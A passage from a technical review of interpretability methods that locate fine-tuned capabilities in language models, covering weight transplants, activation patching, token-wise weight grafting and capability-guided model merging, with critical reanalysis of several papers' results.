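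Researchers could test this directly by holding the selected neurons at the base model's values and repeating the instruction tuning on everything else. If the new expert writes in capitals as well as the old one, the capability does not depend on changes to those neurons. The original transplant score would still be correct, but it would describe where one training run happened to make its changes. Comparing several experts trained with different random seeds would show how often the same neurons are selected.

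#### Edits that hold up when the question changes

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly answers Hase and colleagues. It compares ways of choosing where to edit or remove facts, and finds that the choice affects how robust the edits are. Some methods select components that turn a fact already in the model's internal state into the required form of answer. Edits to these components tend to fail when a question calls for the fact in another form. Edits to the components that supply the fact hold up better, because they keep the information from entering the internal state.

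The two results are compatible. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer, and edits in many places can do that. *Mechanistic Unlearning* measured whether the change survived a different kind of question, and edits in fewer places achieve this. Similarly, two slices could have the same restoration effect on one set of prompts even if one restores the ability to follow the instruction and the other restores only the answers to familiar prompts. Rewording the instruction, asking for capitals in another language or requesting a table instead of a paragraph might reveal this difference.

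## Where a capability is written and where it takes effect

A component can matter because training changed its weights or because it passes on a signal from earlier components. Copying both weights and activations between the same two models can help tell these cases apart.

### Copying activations from one model to another

In cross-model activation patching, the base model and the expert get the same prompt:

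1. Run the expert on the prompt and save the output of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
3. Measure the readout and calculate how much of the gap the patch has closed.

With P for the readout in the patched run, the result is

activation effect = (P − B) / (E − B)

This is the restoration effect with P in place of T, so a component's activation effect and its weight effect are on the same scale. The patched run still uses only the base model's weights.

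The method comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024), a study of why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at tracking objects in boxes. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for instance "The apple is in Box F", and ends with words such as "Box F contains the". The base model was right on 66% of 500 prompts, and two versions trained on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right on 82%. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

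Prakash and colleagues first identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task as well as the whole model. When they replaced every other head's output with an average and left the MLPs intact, accuracy stayed at 66%. The same 72 heads reached 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, so arithmetic training seems to have kept most of the mechanism and added to it. Some of these heads detect the position of the right object in the list, some carry this position to the end of the prompt, and others use it to retrieve the object's name.

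They then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from each arithmetic model into Llama-7B. The outputs of the fetching heads raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the arithmetic models' level. The outputs of the heads that carry the position also improved it substantially. The base model could evidently use the experts' activations, although training might have led the experts to encode position differently.

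The fetching heads' outputs depend on the position signal they receive, and copying that signal alone already helps the base model, so we can't conclude that arithmetic training mainly improved these heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes both from heads that joined the mechanism during training and from better encoding in the original heads. Transplanting the fetching heads' weights would help settle this, because the heads would then receive the base model's own position signal and any gain would have to come from their weights.

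### Three small circuits

The difference between the two tests is easiest to see in a circuit with two components, a writer and a reader. The writer multiplies an input of 1 by its weight, a. The reader multiplies the writer's output by its own weight, b, and the result, a × b, is the readout. In each circuit below, the readout is 0 in the base model and 1 in the expert, but the circuits differ in which weights training changed.

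| Circuit | Base (a, b) | Expert (a, b) | Writer: activation effect | Writer: weight effect | Reader: activation effect | Reader: weight effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the writer changed | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the reader changed | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both changed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only the writer changed, the reader is a relay, like the late neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. The reader could be an attention head that was already able to pass on formatting information in the base model but received none.

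If training changed only the component that reads a signal, the base model already produced that signal but didn't use it. An attention head that learned to read an existing signal scores 1 on both tests.

If both the writer and the reader changed, transplanting either one alone restores nothing, because the base model's reader doesn't respond to the expert writer's signal, and its writer doesn't produce the signal that the expert's reader needs. In a real model the base weights would rarely be exactly zero, but the problem remains. With base values of 0.1 for both weights, each transplant would close only 9% of the gap.

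The reader's activation effect is 1 in all three circuits, so activation patching alone can't tell them apart. Its weight effect is nonzero only in the circuit where just the reader changed, so it can't distinguish the other two. To find out whether a reader with a low weight effect is just a relay, researchers can copy the writer's activation into the base model, with and without the reader's new weights. The activation alone restores the capability if only the writer changed, but the reader's new weights are also needed if both changed.

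#### Activation effects grow along a chain

Activation effects also depend on a component's depth in the network. Suppose three components in a row each multiply their input by 0.5 in the base model and by 1 in the expert. For an input of 1, the readout is 0.125 in the base model and 1 in the expert.

| Component | Activation effect | Weight effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.43 | 0.14 |
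| Third | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Training changed all three components equally, and their weight effects are equal too. Their activation effects increase along the chain because each activation also includes the effects of changes to earlier components. Nothing before the first component changed, so it receives the same input in both models. Copying its weights therefore produces the same output as copying its activation, and it scores the same on both tests. This holds for any component with no changes before it, provided that the slice contains all of its changed weights and the patch copies its full output at every token.

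### One activation that restores most of an improvement

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to a plain prompt and to a version with misleading text around it. It can reduce sycophancy, such as agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggests. Several of the methods they studied train the model to keep some internal state similar across the two prompts.

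One study compared the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B with variants given consistency training, using 300 multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. Copying a single residual-stream activation from a middle layer of one variant into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain, counting only questions that the variant answered correctly and on which the original model gave the suggested wrong answer.

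The researchers selected these questions because the original model answers them all incorrectly and the variant answers them all correctly, so the two accuracies are 0% and 100%. The patched model therefore answered 78% of them correctly. This figure doesn't show whether the patch did harm on questions that the original model already answered correctly. If the selection contained 100 questions and the patch spoiled 20 correct answers elsewhere, the net gain would be 58 answers.

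The result also can't show where training stored the change, because the residual stream has no weights of its own. Copying its state at a middle layer transfers the combined effect of all the changes in earlier layers, much like copying the last activation in the chain above. In the two methods that Gautam and colleagues introduce, training changed only the attention weights, not the MLP weights, using small added matrices (LoRA). The change must therefore be stored in the attention weights, but patching the residual stream doesn't show in which layers.

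The result does narrow the search a little. The layers after the patch still had the original model's weights, so most of the gain on these questions doesn't require changing those layers. Transplanting the attention changes one layer at a time would narrow the search further. Gautam and colleagues also found that blocking the change in the residual stream at any middle layer removed nearly all of the effect. But layers communicate only through the residual stream, so this finding doesn't help much to locate the change either. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a complete causal mechanism.

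### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

Sun and colleagues used both tests on the same models and prompts. For components before the anchor layer, both tests measured similarity to the anchor direction, the internal state that stands for following the instruction.

On the capitals task in Llama-3.2-3B, the two tests identified largely different components. The strongest activation effects were in middle-layer heads and nearby neurons, while the strongest weight effects were more often in early-layer neurons. After the anchor layer, where effects were measured by closeness to the expert's next-token probabilities, neurons mattered more than heads.

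Sun and colleagues interpret this as a process with three stages. Early neurons produce features that represent the instruction. Middle-layer heads collect these features and combine them into the state at the anchor layer, and later neurons turn that state into text that follows the instruction. This account fits their knockout and restoration tests, in which the heads were necessary but restored little by themselves. They found a similar pattern for all six formatting instructions.

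#### Expected and unexpected parts of the pattern

Some of this pattern would appear even if training had changed every layer equally. In the chain of three components, activation effects were largest just before the readout. The anchor in Llama-3.2-3B is after layer 17 of 28, so one would expect large activation effects in the middle layers anyway. The fact that the effects are concentrated there is weak evidence that these heads have a special role.

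The early weight effects are more informative, since weight effects did not depend on position in the chain. But single transplants may still favour early components. An early neuron receives similar inputs in both models, whereas a middle-layer head may need a signal that only the expert's early neurons produce. Without that signal, the head's new weights lack the input they need. This is the circuit in which both components changed. Training might have changed the middle-layer heads in equally important ways that transplanting them one at a time would not reveal. The missing key and value weights may also lower the heads' scores.

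Researchers could check this by transplanting the early neurons as a group, then scoring every head again in the partly transplanted model. If the heads' weight effects stay low, the view that they are mostly relays becomes much more convincing. If the effects rise sharply, training wrote part of the capability into the heads too. Scoring the heads again in the 3B model would take only minutes.

The last stage is partly a matter of definition, because Sun and colleagues treat components after the anchor as the ones that carry out the instruction and score them by their effect on the output. The finding that neurons matter more than heads at this stage is empirical, though the neuron transplants also copied more weights. Sun and colleagues also converted what the neurons add to the residual stream into scores for vocabulary tokens. Later neurons often corresponded to recognisable features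 of the output, while early neurons were more abstract. This fits the account, but early neurons unrelated to the instruction might look just as abstract.

### Tracing the suppliers of a head

If the three-stage account is right, the early neurons should supply the signal that the middle-layer heads pass on. Sun and colleagues test this by starting from a head with a large activation effect and working backwards:

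1. Calculate the gradient of the anchor readout with respect to the head's input in the base model. This shows which change in the input would raise the readout fastest, and they call it the need direction.
2. Hold this direction fixed and measure how far the head's input extends along it, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products.
3. For each earlier component, estimate how much its weight change would increase this quantity.
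4. Divide by the gap between the expert and the base model on the anchor readout, and average over prompts.

With g for the need direction and x for the head's input, the score of a possible supplier is

supply score = average over prompts of [Σ Δθₚ × ∂(x · g)/∂θₚ / (E − B)]

The sum runs over the weights in the supplier's slice. Suppose the head's input has only two entries, the need direction is (2, −1), and a neuron's weight change would alter the input by (0.03, 0.01). The estimated gain is 2 × 0.03 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the gap is 0.5, the supply score is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

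Sun and colleagues traced suppliers from each of the 20 heads with the largest activation effects. They then compared the neurons they found with those ranked highest by weight effect. The table shows the average overlap between the two lists across the six formatting tasks.

| Model | Best-matching head | Top 5 heads | All 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.542 | 0.493 | 0.353 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.572 | 0.495 | 0.342 |
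| Llama-2-13B | 0.543 | 0.505 | 0.365 |

For the best-matching head, the overlap ranged from 0.380 for highlighting passages in the 8B model to 0.775 for capitals in the 3B model. The average over all 20 heads is the fairest summary, because picking the best match after seeing the results makes the overlap look higher than it typically is.

About a third of the neurons on a typical traced list were therefore also on the list ranked by weight effect, which is far above chance. The best-match figures for single tasks are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests that each list had 200 neurons. Two random lists of that length would share well under 1% of their neurons.

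#### Why the two lists are not independent

Chance is too weak a baseline because both lists come from gradients of the same anchor readout. For example, a neuron's weight change might raise this readout by an estimated 0.05, with 0.03 passing through head A, 0.01 through head B and 0.01 through neither. The first-order weight score counts the full 0.05, while tracing from head A counts the 0.03. Because the traced score is part of the total, neurons with a high total will often have a high traced score too.

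The lists also share Δθ, the base model and the gap, so they can share errors. If the gradient underestimates a neuron because it is barely active in the base model, that neuron will probably be missing from both lists. The overlap therefore can't confirm that the weight ranking found the right neurons. Sun and colleagues' rule is to accept a traced neuron as a source only if it also has a strong effect in an exact transplant. This would be a good safeguard, but they ran exact transplants on neurons only in limited cases.

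The overlap is some evidence that the highest-ranked neurons affect the anchor through the selected heads. If their effect bypassed those heads, tracing from the heads would tend to find other neurons. We would need the overlap for ordinary heads in the same layers to judge how strong this evidence is. If that overlap were 0.30, an average of 0.35 would be little evidence about the selected heads in particular.

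Researchers could test the route exactly, without gradients, by transplanting the early neurons into the base model while holding the outputs of the selected heads at the base model's values. If the neurons normally close 60% of the anchor gap but only 10% when the heads are held fixed, most of their effect depends on those heads. Holding the same number of ordinary heads fixed would serve as a control.

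For these formatting tasks, there is fairly good evidence that large weight effects and large activation effects occur in different components. The claim that the early neurons supply the middle-layer heads is plausible but less well supported, because it relies mainly on two related gradient scores.

### Changing the weights from token to token

An ordinary transplant uses the copied weights for every token in the prompt, so it can't show which tokens they matter for. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) solve this by switching between the base model's and the expert's weights from one token to the next.

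They used the method to study how models recall facts learned in fine-tuning. Suppose a model has learned that Zendaya co-starred with Timothée Chalamet and has to continue "Zendaya starred in a movie with". It could find the name by two routes:

- **Enrichment:** while the model processes "Zendaya", its layers add information about her co-star to the residual stream. Attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt.
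- **Recall:** the state at "Zendaya" contains no information about the new film. At the last token, the layers use her identity to look up the co-star.

Activation patching can't separate these routes well because it overwrites what the model computed earlier. Replacing the residual stream at the last token in an early layer may delete information that determines what attention fetches from "Zendaya", while replacing it in a late layer may delete what attention has already fetched. The layers after the patch also still have the receiving model's weights. Changing the weights instead leaves the earlier information in place and changes only what the model does with it.

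#### How the method works

Each component c has a mask entry γ for each token position t:

weights of component c at token t = base model's weights if γ_c(t) = 0, expert's weights if γ_c(t) = 1

The model processes the prompt one token at a time. Before each token, the program inserts the expert's weights wherever the mask is 1, and after the token is processed, it restores the base model's weights. The keys and values computed for each token stay in memory, so later tokens can attend to them even if those later tokens are processed with different weights. If the mask is the same at every token, this is an ordinary transplant.

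Nief and colleagues tested four small models: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion), Gemma 1.1 (2.2 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion). They invented 1,000 films, each with two real actors. For each film they wrote five short articles and five questions or single sentences, which gave about 10,000 training examples. They got similar results when they also invented the actors, and when the training data assigned real actors to the wrong real films.

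The main test prompt has the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counts as correct if the right name is among the five most likely next tokens.

#### Two places in the sentence

In the first experiments, each token used either all of the expert's weights or none.

| Tokens that use the expert's weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the expert's in all four models |
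| Last token only | Much better in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name only | Partial recovery in some models |
| All except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| All except the first actor's name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |

In Gemma, using the expert's weights at the last token alone restored more than half of the expert's accuracy. A model can therefore recall a new fact about an actor even if it processed the actor's name with weights that were never trained on that fact. GPT-2 XL seems to rely more on enrichment. Nief and colleagues suggest that it may also extract the information at tokens between the name and the end of the prompt, which could explain why it still does fairly well without the expert's weights at the last token.

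The near-zero result in the last row is less surprising given that the name and the last token make up three of the seven words in the Brad Pitt prompt, and the other four are "starred in a movie". However, the results were similar for a longer prompt, "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named". In this prompt, the name and the last token make up a smaller share of the words, and the last word is no longer part of the phrase that describes the relation. This makes it more likely that the last position matters because the model is about to answer, whatever word is there.

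#### How much knowledge returns

Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure. Nief and colleagues print some randomly chosen examples in which Gemma used the expert's weights only at the last token. In one, the right first name, Elizabeth, ranked fourth with a probability of 4%, while Julie had 49.5%. In another, the right name, Uta, ranked fifth with 0.8%, while John had 90.1%. Both answers count as correct, though the model would almost certainly have written another name in the second case.

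One reason to count leniently is that a name can be split into tokens in several ways. Another is that a mixture of two models' weights sometimes gives high probability to common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they counted only the most likely token, or the ten most likely, but each route alone looked weaker under stricter counting. The two routes together restore most of the capability, but one route alone often makes the right name more likely without making it the model's answer.

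How much each route restores on its own also depends on the training. Each route alone restored less when the learning rate was ten times lower and ordinary text was mixed into the training data. The same was true when Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewritten versions of each article. Using the expert's weights at both the name and the last token still came close to the expert's accuracy, and using them everywhere else did no better than the base model.

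#### Which weights recall the fact

Nief and colleagues use the reversal curse to find the components behind the recall route. A model trained only on sentences of the form "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with Josh Hartnett" usually can't complete the sentence when it starts with Josh Hartnett. They train a task model on one order of the names and a relation model on both orders. Both models learn this kind of sentence, but only the relation model can complete it in the tested order. In the transplant, the task model is the base model and the relation model is the expert.

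In Gemma and Llama, copying only the attention output matrices and the MLPs at the last token worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and MLP weights at that token. Copying only the last quarter of the layers produced most of the effect. Leaving out the output matrices lowered top-5 accuracy by more than a quarter. Once a model knows the form of the task, learning a new fact seems to need little change to the query, key and value weights.

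Those weights still matter for the task itself. In another experiment, Nief and colleagues started from the original pretrained model and, at the last token, combined the task model's attention with the relation model's output matrices and MLPs. This hybrid recovered well over half the full performance when it also used the task model's attention at the first actor's name. Attention at the name apparently has to put information into a form the last token can use, but this step need not be specific to the fact.

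Knocking out a component can harm recall even if that component didn't change when the model learned the new fact. This may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who found that knocking out attention harmed factual recall more than knocking out MLPs.

One weakness is that the task model had already seen the same pairs of actors in the other order. It may have stored part of each fact in a form it couldn't use for the test. The transplanted weights might then contain only what the model needs to answer in the new direction, instead of the whole fact.

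#### Applying the method to instructions

Late-layer MLPs seem to matter most for recalling these facts, while the weight effects for formatting instructions were strongest in early neurons. These findings are compatible because looking up a name and reading an instruction are different tasks, but they are a reason not to expect every capability to follow the three stages that Sun and colleagues describe.

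Switching weights by token could also test that account directly. If the early neurons detect the request for capitals, using the expert's weights for these neurons only at the words "in capital letters" should restore much of the anchor state, while using them only at the last token of the prompt should restore little. The opposite result would mean that the early neurons act where the answer begins, so the middle-layer heads would not need to carry their signal there from the instruction.

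## Reusing located parameters to combine experts

Developers often want one model with the abilities of several experts. Instead of training a new model, they can merge the experts by calculating a single set of weights from theirs. The simplest way is to average every weight, but this weakens each expert's changes to the base model. With three experts, a change that only one of them made keeps a third of its size, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

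One way to combine experts is to use transplant scores to take each component mainly from the expert whose changes there matter most. This also tests the scores on a new task, whereas the restoration and knockout experiments used the same pairs of models as the search. If the scores identify useful parameters, using them to choose should work better than averaging when several experts have important changes in the same components. ACT and some mask-based methods also combine experts, but without transplant scores.

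### Dividing components by score

Sun and colleagues calculate a score s for each expert on each head and neuron, using either exact transplants or the gradient estimate. They then set negative scores to zero and divide each score by the total:

share of expert k = max(s_k, 0) / sum over all experts of max(s, 0)

merged slice = base + sum over all experts of (share of expert k × Δθ of expert k)

Suppose that on one neuron the instruction expert scores 0.06, the maths expert 0.02 and the code expert −0.01. Their shares are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If one of the neuron's weights changed by 0.04, −0.02 and 0.10 in the three experts, it changes by 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.025 in the merged model. Plain averaging would change it by 0.04, mostly because of the code expert, whose changes to this neuron seem to do harm.

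If no expert scores above zero, the rule averages all of them, so three experts that each score −0.03 would each get a third of the neuron. But if one of them scored 0.0001 instead, it would get the whole neuron. Most neurons probably have little to do with any of the capabilities, so their shares mainly reflect noise. Requiring a minimum score before departing from the average would avoid this.

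The scores of different experts must also be comparable. The formulas work with any readout and don't specify one for mathematics or code, where a single anchor direction may not exist. If a different readout doubled all of the instruction expert's scores, its share in the example would rise from 0.75 to 0.86, even though the neuron's function hadn't changed.

The formulas also don't cover weights outside the head and neuron slices. If the head slices in Llama-2-13B leave out the key and value weights, as in the general definition, these and the embeddings make up about 2.4 billion of the model's 13 billion weights. A merged model needs them too, and the results could differ noticeably depending on whether they come from the base model, one expert or the average.

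### Results with three experts

Sun and colleagues merged three published experts trained from Llama-2-13B: WizardLM-13B for instructions, WizardMath-13B for mathematics and Llama-2-13B-Code-Alpaca for code. They tested the merged models on two programming benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP), two mathematics benchmarks (MATH and GSM8K), a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and IFEval.

They compared their rule with plain averaging and five other methods, none of which is designed to locate a capability. Task arithmetic multiplies the experts' changes by a common factor and adds them up. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones before merging. They also combined each of these two methods with DARE, which first drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. WIDEN sets each expert's influence by how far the size and direction of its weights have moved from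 the base model's.

The next table gives average scores. The last three columns leave out IFEval and follow from the published scores on the other five benchmarks.

| Experts combined | Score-based, all six | Best rival, all six | Score-based, no IFEval | Best rival, no IFEval | Plain average, no IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code + instruction | 37.75 | 34.53 (DARE with TIES) | 34.5 | 34.8 (DARE with TIES) | 32.8 |
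| Instruction + maths | 37.65 | 36.74 (WIDEN) | 37.6 | 37.9 (WIDEN) | 35.7 |
| All three | 37.79 | 36.99 (WIDEN) | 36.9 | 38.1 (WIDEN) | 34.6 |
| Code + maths | 33.16 | 33.74 (WIDEN) | 34.9 | 35.7 (task arithmetic) | 31.5 |

The score-based rule had the best average across all six benchmarks in three of the four combinations. Without IFEval, another merging method leads in all four, although two of those leads are only about 0.3 points, equivalent to solving two or three more of HumanEval's 164 problems, which is too small a difference to mean much. The rule's advantage over the other methods comes from instruction following, the capability on which Sun and colleagues developed their method. If they scored the instruction expert on their six formatting tasks, which come from IFEval, then IFEval tests the same kinds of instruction that determined the shares.

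Sun and colleagues explain the weaker result for code and maths by suggesting that these two experts learned similar kinds of structured reasoning, so that ordinary merging already works well. The recalculation suggests a simpler explanation: neither expert improves on the base model's IFEval score, so there was little instruction following to preserve. (Their table also lists a gain of 19.90 points over plain averaging on GSM8K for this pair. The two scores are 59.90 and 49.00, so the gain should be 10.90.)

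Without IFEval, the score-based rule still beats plain averaging by 1.7 to 3.4 points, but so do some methods that use no information about where a capability is located. Part of the gain may come from the strength of the changes. Averaging two experts halves the changes of each, while the score-based rule can keep one expert's changes to a component at nearly full strength. Task arithmetic, which can also apply stronger changes than averaging, reached 64.7 on GSM8K for code and maths.

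The best IFEval result is hard to explain by localisation. The merged code and instruction model scored 53.97, while the instruction expert scored 35.51 and the base model 23.59. The merged model's gain over the base model was therefore about 2.5 times the instruction expert's. Keeping the right components could explain why a merged model matches its expert, but not why it scores 18 points higher. Plain averaging of the same two experts also beat the instruction expert, with 40.30. Perhaps WizardLM's changes are too strong for this benchmark and work better when diluted. One could test this by adding them to the base model at half strength, without the code expert.

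One way to test the scores is to shuffle them among the neurons of each layer and merge again. The experts would have the same mix of large and small shares, but assigned to neurons at random. If the new merged model did as well on IFEval as the original one, the location of the instruction-following neurons could not explain the original's success.

### Swapping layers between a language and a maths expert

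Whole layers are much larger slices, but they can be useful for merging. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, wanted a model that could solve maths problems in languages with hardly any maths training data. They trained two kinds of expert from Llama-3.1-8B, one on maths problems in English and the other on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the outer layers of the maths expert with those of the language expert.

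They first looked at where training had changed the weights. In the language experts, the largest changes were in the attention weights of the first and last few layers, while the maths experts had changed mainly in the second half of the network. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, so their next test is more convincing. In a reverse transplant, they reset the first five and last two layers of the maths experts to the base model's values, and the experts kept their improvement in maths. Choosing rows of weights by size of change worked much less well, because the experts needed more than 70% to 80% of the parameters to maintain their performance.

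The best merged models took the first three to five of their 32 layers, and up to two of the last layers, from the language expert. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged the embeddings and other weights outside the layers. They also tried averaging the layers next to each join, but this made no significant difference, probably because the experts had trained only briefly and were still similar.

They tested the models on MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into several languages. Each language had nine merged models, one for each pairing of its three language experts with the three maths experts. The table shows average scores.

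| Language | Base model | Language expert | Maths expert | Plain averaging | Layer swap, default | Layer swap, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Layer swapping clearly helped in Swahili and Telugu, made little difference in Bengali and made results worse in Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that their Japanese experts were weak and that the maths experts were already fairly good in Japanese. They say layer swapping beat the experts and other merging methods by 10% across the four languages. But the table doesn't show this advantage over the maths expert, which averages 32.7, the same as the default layer swap. The best setting scores about one point higher.

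For Swahili, training on both data sets together averaged 32.1, almost the same as the default swap. The best swapped model reached 37.2 and the best jointly trained model 32.8, but the swapped model was the best of nine, chosen after trying several settings, while the jointly trained model was the best of three.

The gains in Swahili and Telugu fit the view that the outer layers translate between the user's language and an internal representation close to English, while the middle layers carry out the mathematical reasoning. However, swapping in an equal number of the language expert's middle layers would better test whether the outer layers are special.

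### Output matrices from a reasoning model

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) propose that reasoning ability depends mainly on the output matrices of the attention modules. In the largest reasoning models they examined, these matrices had changed more than any others. To test the idea, they copied one kind of matrix at a time, in all layers, from the expert DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The expert has further training on worked reasoning. They tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

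| Weights copied | Problems solved | Share of the gap closed | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2 | 0 | 2,421 |
| Attention output matrices | 6 | 0.8 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0 | −0.4 | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0 | −0.4 | 15,532 |
| All (expert) | 7 | 1 | 11,892 |

Closing 80% of the gap with one kind of matrix is impressive, but the gap is only five problems, so a gain of four could be due to chance. The negative scores don't show that the other matrices are unimportant. The model with the expert's MLPs repeated a few words endlessly, which suggests that these MLPs don't work with the base model's attention. The claim would be much stronger if a reverse transplant showed that the expert loses its reasoning ability with the base model's output matrices but keeps it with the base model's MLPs.

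In models with 7 billion parameters, copying the output matrices no longer improved accuracy noticeably, although the answers still got longer. Shao and Wu suspected that the two models' normalisation weights were too different, but copying those as well did not help. They then tried training instead, updating only the output matrices, normalisation weights, embeddings and final logit layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. This raised the share of AIME problems solved from 16.7% to 36.7%, the same as with full training. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the partly trained model scored 52.0% and the fully trained model 59.1%.

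Shao and Wu's success in training a tenth of the weights doesn't show that ordinary training stores the ability in those weights, and the same limit applies to the biases that Panigrahi and colleagues tested. Shao and Wu also didn't train an equally large part of the MLPs for comparison. They acknowledge that they studied few model families and benchmarks, and that some of their evidence is qualitative.

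There seems to be no direct replication from 2026. The closest follow-up is *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which replaced the output matrices of Llama-3.1 with those of a DeepSeek-trained reasoning model, one layer at a time. Replacing them in the middle layers raised GSM8K accuracy slightly, which is weak support at best. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) copied whole layers from a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about images. Models that received its middle and late layers kept the improvement in reasoning. These are roughly the layers in which the maths experts changed most, but copying whole layers does not separate the effect of the output matrices from that of the other parameters.

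### Merging as a test of localisation

A merge can succeed even if the scores behind it are wrong. Plain averaging uses no scores, yet it produced a model that followed instructions better than the instruction expert. A rule with wrong scores could work because several slices are each enough to produce the capability, or because it happens to apply the changes at a good strength.

A selection method could also succeed by choosing changes that do almost nothing. *ReasonAny* (2026) added 10% of a reasoning expert's changes to Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 83.18 on GSM8K when the changes were to the weights with the smallest gradients, but its performance collapsed when they were to the weights with the largest. The paper concludes that reasoning is mostly located in low-gradient weights. But Qwen2.5-7B was already good at such problems, and small changes to low-gradient weights barely affect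 a model, so the high score may mainly reflect existing ability that the changes left intact.

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set contained a pretrained model and two models derived from it, one trained for reasoning and one for following instructions. The researchers measured how similar the activations in different parts of each model were, then looked for neighbouring layers whose place in this pattern had shifted most between the pretrained model and the reasoning model. They copied these layers, which made up 15% to 35% of the network, into the instruction-tuned model and used equally large slices from elsewhere as a control.

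On average, this raised accuracy by 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025. Copying the same number of layers from positions outside the selected ones lowered accuracy. The selected layers did better than the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, although only eight of the confidence intervals exclude zero. They also did better than layers chosen by how much their weights changed.

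Lee and colleagues also counted how many problems each model gained and lost. With the selected layers, the models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for layers from elsewhere. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%. These counts distinguish a transplant that added little from one that added a lot but damaged something else, which overall accuracy can't do.

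These controls make it unlikely that any block of layers from a reasoning model would work. But the choice of layers depended on the prompts used to find them. Lee and colleagues first used 87 problems from MATH-500. When they repeated the search with AIME 2025 problems, the selected layers beat the average of three random blocks on AIME in only one of six models. If the method found the layers responsible for mathematical reasoning in general, harder mathematics problems should have led to similar layers. The reasoning models were less accurate on AIME, though, which may have weakened the signal.

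A merge can also fail when the scores are right. Suppose two experts depend on the same neuron, and one raises a weight by 0.04 while the other lowers it by 0.04. Each scores 0.05 when transplanted alone, so the score-based rule gives each a share of one half. The changes cancel, and the merged model has neither expert's version of the neuron. No other split would preserve both capabilities in full.

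Even with a single expert, the copied weights may not fit the rest of the receiving model. Lee and colleagues copied the same seven layers from successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B's reasoning training into the original base model. The gain on MATH-500 grew to 14.6 points with the 20,000-step checkpoint, then fell to 6.9 and 8.0 points with the last two, although the reasoning model itself kept improving on AIME late in training. Perhaps its middle layers had come to depend on changes in other layers that the base model lacked.

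To find out why a merge failed, researchers can transplant each expert's selected components into the base model separately. If neither set restores its capability, the selection was probably wrong or incomplete. If each set works alone but the merged model loses one of the capabilities, the experts interfere with each other, and better localisation may not help.
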